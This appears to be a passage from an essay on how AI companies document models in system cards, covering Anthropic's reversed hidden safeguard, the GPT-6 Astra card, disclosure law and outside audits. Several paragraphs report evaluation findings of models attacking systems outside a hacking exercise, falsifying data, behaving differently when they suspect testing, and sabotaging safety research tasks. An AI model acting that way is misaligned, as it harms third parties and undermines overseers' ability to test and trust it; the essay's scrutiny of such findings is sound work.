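Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who had models with similar risks but lacked comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical measure would avoid helping those most willing to break the ban. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

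We can infer little from that estimate about the people affected. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would weaken roughly 30% of their requests. They are probably heavier users than most, which would lower the share, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

On the day of release, Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though they seemed oversensitive. He objected to Anthropic misleading users and said he could no longer trust the model for his own work. Goldman (2026) collected other criticisms in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai pointed out that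 Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else.

Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June, a day after the release, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reproduced its fuller explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. It believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner. Under the new policy, Opus 4.8 openly takes over flagged requests in Anthropic's apps, and developers receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false alarms.

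The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. According to Fortune (2026), Howard proposed the opposite restriction, under which the laboratory with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it.

The episode is good evidence for long disclosures, because a two-page card would probably have left the safeguard out. Users would have struggled to detect it from the model's answers, but readers of the card found it within hours, and the company abandoned the secrecy within a day.

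It also shows that readers can miss a disclosure in a long system card. The passage was a small part of a 319-page document, and the list of classifiers that Lambert quoted from the launch post did not include it. The people who raised the alarm were largely AI researchers and developers, who understood the passage and stood to lose from it. A similar passage about tax advice might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Even thezvi, a blogger who regularly reviews system cards, said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he would skip whatever had changed little since the previous cards.

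### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September as web pages, whose roughly 250,000 characters would fill about 80 printed pages. It covers subjects including health advice, factual errors, alignment and resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own risk framework. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The card also describes internal safeguards, including encrypted copies of the model and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop its work.

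As with Fable 5, outsiders produced some of the most informative results. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and might act differently in a real one.

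Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days with the model, which often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates substantial evidence that the model was well aligned, and OpenAI included that caveat with the figures.

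OpenAI also reports an unfavourable result, a decline in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary published the same day as the full card, includes this result, so readers did not have to search the card for it. Such a summary partly solves the problem of long cards, as long as the company includes the bad news.

The Astra card has a dated change log too. On 22 September OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had set up the original runs wrongly. The log does not give the old scores, so readers can't tell from it how large the error was. Other entries record new limitations in the alignment section and new appendices on two more GPT-6 models and a product built on Astra, so the card now covers several releases.

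### What remains of the 2019 design

| | Model card (2019) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One to two pages | 319 pages at launch | Web pages, about 250,000 characters |
| Likely reader | Developers, users, policymakers and people the model affects | Mainly safety specialists and developers | Much the same, with a one-page overview for others |
| Intended use | Own section, with unsuitable uses | General use for Fable 5, vetted partners for Mythos 5; link to a usage policy | Broad release, with stricter rules for under-18s |
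| Training data | Ideally as detailed as the test data | About half a page | One sentence in the section on data and training |
| Disaggregated results | By group and combination of groups | Mostly by topic and product setting | By topic and setting; separate tests for under-18s |
| Dangerous-capability tests | None | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research | Include hacking, rated "Critical" |
| Corrections | New card for a new version | Dated list | Dated list, with appendices for later releases |

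Mitchell and colleagues wanted results reported separately for different groups of people. The laboratories split many results, but mostly by the model's configuration, for example with and without safeguards. This suits a general-purpose model whose behaviour depends heavily on its settings, but it doesn't show whether the model works worse for some people.

Anthropic tested for social bias with a standard set of questions covering age, race, gender, disability and other attributes, and reported one overall bias score for each of two question types. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the model did worse on disability than on race, or how it did on combinations such as older women.

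The results for languages have the same problem. Anthropic writes that output quality varies by language, but gives only one average per test. On a test in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, the average accuracy was 93.2%. The same average could come from 60% in one language and 94% in each of the other 41. The testers could easily report results by language, since they already know the language of every question.

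OpenAI's tests for under-18s come closer to the original idea. They cover six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all of them. But they measure whether the model follows special rules for teenagers, not how well it serves teenagers compared with adults.

### What the law requires

Part of this disclosure is now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new or substantially modified model of this kind, they must publish a transparency report with the release date, a way to contact them, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise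 their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

A developer can comply by including this information in a larger document, and the Act names system cards and model cards as examples. Some lines in the Fable 5 card closely match the Act's list, such as the link to a support page and the statement that the model outputs only text. But SB 53 does not require results by group or a description of the training data, and it lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets or security.

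The EU AI Act requires more detail, but most of it does not have to be made public. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give separate information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their own products, and publish a summary of the training content. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a standard documentation form. Under the code, providers of the most capable models should also send the AI Office a detailed safety report, and publish a summary of it only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

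The documentation for authorities must cover where the training data came from and how the provider selected it, cleaned it and checked it for bias. The AI Office can therefore ask Anthropic for far more detail about Fable 5's training data than the half page in the system card provides.

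## What outsiders found when they checked system cards

Regulators can demand more information than a system card contains, but everyone else has to work with what the company publishes. Since early 2025, researchers, journalists and bloggers have been checking that material for gaps. They have found missing cards, weak arguments, claims that nobody can check, and cards so long that few people read them.

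### Missing and late cards

Google researchers led the original model cards paper, yet in spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a card. On 3 April, TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported Google's explanation that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to violate promises made to the US government and at international summits.

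In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), released on 16 April, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google published a fuller version on 27 June. In late August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model and that the company was keeping its public commitments.

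Google may well have tested Gemini 2.5 properly before release, but the complaint was that people used it for weeks without any public account of the results. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, notes that Google publishes technical reports only after a model leaves the experimental stage and reserves some safety findings for a separate audit. Google also decides for itself when that stage ends.

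OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no plans to publish a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The news site Transformer pointed out that OpenAI had also initially released Deep Research, its tool for writing research reports, without a card.

OpenAI's reason is somewhat persuasive if a card exists only to warn of new dangers, since a model weaker than one already documented probably adds few. But developers building on GPT-4.1 need to know where it fails. GPT-4.1 also beat some of OpenAI's existing models on programming tests. California's law now defines frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them, so companies have less discretion over which models qualify.

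Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. Only nine models had such a result by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

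The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, so the count measures disclosure, not testing. It also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, so a company that documented only its main models would still score badly. Neither limitation explains why 22 of the 31 published results came out after launch, too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt a model on its first day.

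### Conclusions without reasons

Laboratories that publish a card usually report tests of dangerous capabilities and then conclude that the risk is acceptable. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objected that the companies rarely explain how the results support that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman's clearest example is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI gave o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and did not say which scores would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but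 Stein-Perlman found that it mostly didn't explain what they meant.

He also doubted that the companies had tried hard enough at elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model. A model that lacks a tool or gives up early may score badly on a task it could do in practice. Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the two sets of scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. DeepMind's score on its only test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model was not dangerous, but its tests had not shown this.

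Stein-Perlman says that he cherry-picked the elicitation examples, because the companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. A more systematic comparison followed in October 2025. It used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests that researchers had drawn up with experts from government, universities, civil society and the AI companies. STREAM has 28 items in six groups:

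- why the test is relevant to a threat
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they elicited the model's best performance
- how the model scored, with the uncertainty
- how humans or some other baseline scored
- how the company interpreted the results

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Not every checklist item applied to every test.

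| Report | Published | Items met at least partly | Gap that the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Effect of an easier answer format |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | No sample question from a private test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | At most 5 of 19 on any test | No human scores |

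The gaps can change what a reader concludes. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google's chart, it showed that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the others, though one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test. In OpenAI's testing, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test where the model picked one correct answer. When the test's makers required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden an improvement. The makers published their recommended format after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

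Every report failed to meet the same seven items. None included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission, which Stein-Perlman complained about, is the most serious because a reader can't tell whether any result would have counted against release.

The companies reasonably reply that a sample question might help an attacker and that details of elicitation might help a competitor. Because the science is unsettled, a company may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together rather than set one fixed pass mark. Reed and colleagues accept much of this, but think a company could black out the sensitive words in a question, give the full details to an independent party, and publish at least some examples of results that would worry it, without binding itself to them.

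Both reviews cover reports from around spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Newer cards may do better, as Anthropic's did in explaining how close Fable 5 came to its biological weapons threshold. The STREAM scores also involve judgment, although the three researchers resolved their disagreements together and invited the companies to object before finalizing the scores.

### Claims nobody outside can check

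Readers may be unable to confirm the facts behind a company's reasoning even when the company explains that reasoning well. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers to see whether an outsider could validate each one using only the information released with it. It scored each claim on six fields covering what someone would need to reproduce the claim. Only 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test was incompletely described, or outsiders had no access to what the testers had used.

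Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and it is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%. Mahule's larger audit rated 38.1% of claims as well supported, but it used a different scale and covered mostly different kinds of document, so the two figures don't conflict.

The Norwegian research institute Simula examined the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest test results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public interface does not offer. When Simula published its findings, both models were offline worldwide because of a US export-control order, so ordinary users could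 not have repeated any of the tests.

Simula also thought that Anthropic had played down bad news by disclosing it under too reassuring a headline. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 was also less resistant to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and handled self-harm risks less well. Simula's summary gives the sevenfold ratio without the underlying rates, so the behaviour may still be rare if the earlier rate was very low.

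Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with rivals and about contamination, which occurs when a developer accidentally trains a model on the questions later used to test it. But Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contaminated data, so it seems to have fallen below its own earlier standard while staying ahead of the other two. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 and regards weak verifiability as an industry-wide problem.

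Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. A laboratory that publishes all its test questions risks the next model learning the answers, and an expensive test is still expensive to repeat even when the laboratory is open about it. Ambiguous wording is harder to justify, because a company gives away little by stating which version of a model it tested, on what and with which settings. Doing so would remove two of the three main failures in Chaudhury's audit.

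### Too long to read, too different to compare

Comparing models takes a lot of reading. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, does much of this reading for everyone else, and his reviews of single cards are often as long as a book. Campsie and colleagues admire the reviews but see the need for them as a sign of how hard the cards have become to understand. Relying on the reviews also leaves many readers dependent on one person's stamina and judgment.

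The cards are not comparable, even when read in full. Laboratories choose different tests, and may run the same test with different versions, tools or settings. The best models now score so close to the maximum on several familiar tests that the differences between their scores mean little. Some important claims, such as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model", have no common measure.

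Campsie and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, responded by condensing the reports into *Model Cards*, a set of 28 trading-card-sized summaries of models from nine laboratories. Nine cover OpenAI models and seven cover Anthropic models. The Astra card has an overall capability score of 99, a few test results, and a short description that mentions both success in mathematics and unfinished work on business tasks. Visitors can compare two models and look for gaps in what the laboratories reported.

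The label is now back to roughly the length that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, but outsiders write it. The format is suitable for a first look, but a single capability score, like any average, can hide variation in the results behind it, and the cards can't include test settings that a laboratory never published.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* takes another route and scores every company on the same 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover everything a company discloses, from its training data to how people use its models, and not only its system cards. The average score rose sharply in 2024 and then fell, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report:

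| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

Part of the fall comes from changes in method. The 2025 edition has new indicators, some more demanding, and includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The researchers had to find the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

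Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies generally scored higher. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

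### The case for imperfect cards

Before 2026, American laboratories wrote system cards largely by choice, and most of the criticism above relies on facts they disclosed. Stein-Perlman could dispute OpenAI's reading of its biology results because OpenAI had published them. Simula learned of the sevenfold increase from Anthropic's card. If critics treat a flawed card more harshly than a missing one, they reward companies that stay silent. It would be fairer to put the same questions to competitors that have disclosed less.

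Outside scrutiny may also improve a laboratory's own reasoning. Staff can sincerely believe on weak evidence that a model is safe, especially when they are in a hurry to release it, and a critic who finds the weak step gives them a reason to look again. There is decent evidence that pressure changes what companies publish. For the 2024 transparency index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic dropped its hidden safeguard within a day of the protests. The fall in the 2025 index also suggests that companies disclose less once nobody is pressing them. Evidence that pressure changes how companies judge risk is harder to find, because outsiders rarely see their internal discussions.

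### Evaluation Cards and outside auditors

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy for scores that readers can't compare. The software it describes gathers published results from many sources and links each one to the exact test, section and scoring rule behind it. For example, it links a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics test MATH to the model's accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500. Each record has four signals showing whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports used comparable settings. A summary view explains these in plain language for policymakers, and a research view lists the technical details.

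The system covers 5,816 models, 635 tests and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, the record lacks at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the limit on the length of the model's answers. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had measured the same thing, but in only 7.2% of all pairs reported by more than one party.

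Evaluation Cards would therefore mainly help with comparison. They would help a little with verification by showing exactly which settings a company left out. They can't supply those settings or a missing system card, and they don't assess whether a company's conclusion follows from its scores. Reuel and colleagues deliberately assign no grades, so any pressure on the companies has to come from readers.

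Auditors with access to confidential material could check claims that readers can't. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met members of the Trump administration's AI task force and agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company will also form an internal team by the same date and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

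This remedy best suits claims that outsiders can't verify, because an auditor could rerun a private test or inspect the training data without publishing either. An auditor could also ask what result would have stopped a release, if the company's contract allows that question. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that an evaluation's results depend on its context as well as its technical method, and compares this with the conflicts of interest that academics have to declare. Under this agreement, each company will hire its own auditor, and the Reuters account mentions no duty to publish what the auditor finds. None of the nine Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's count is among the six signatories, so the agreement does nothing about the 813 releases without any safety disclosure.
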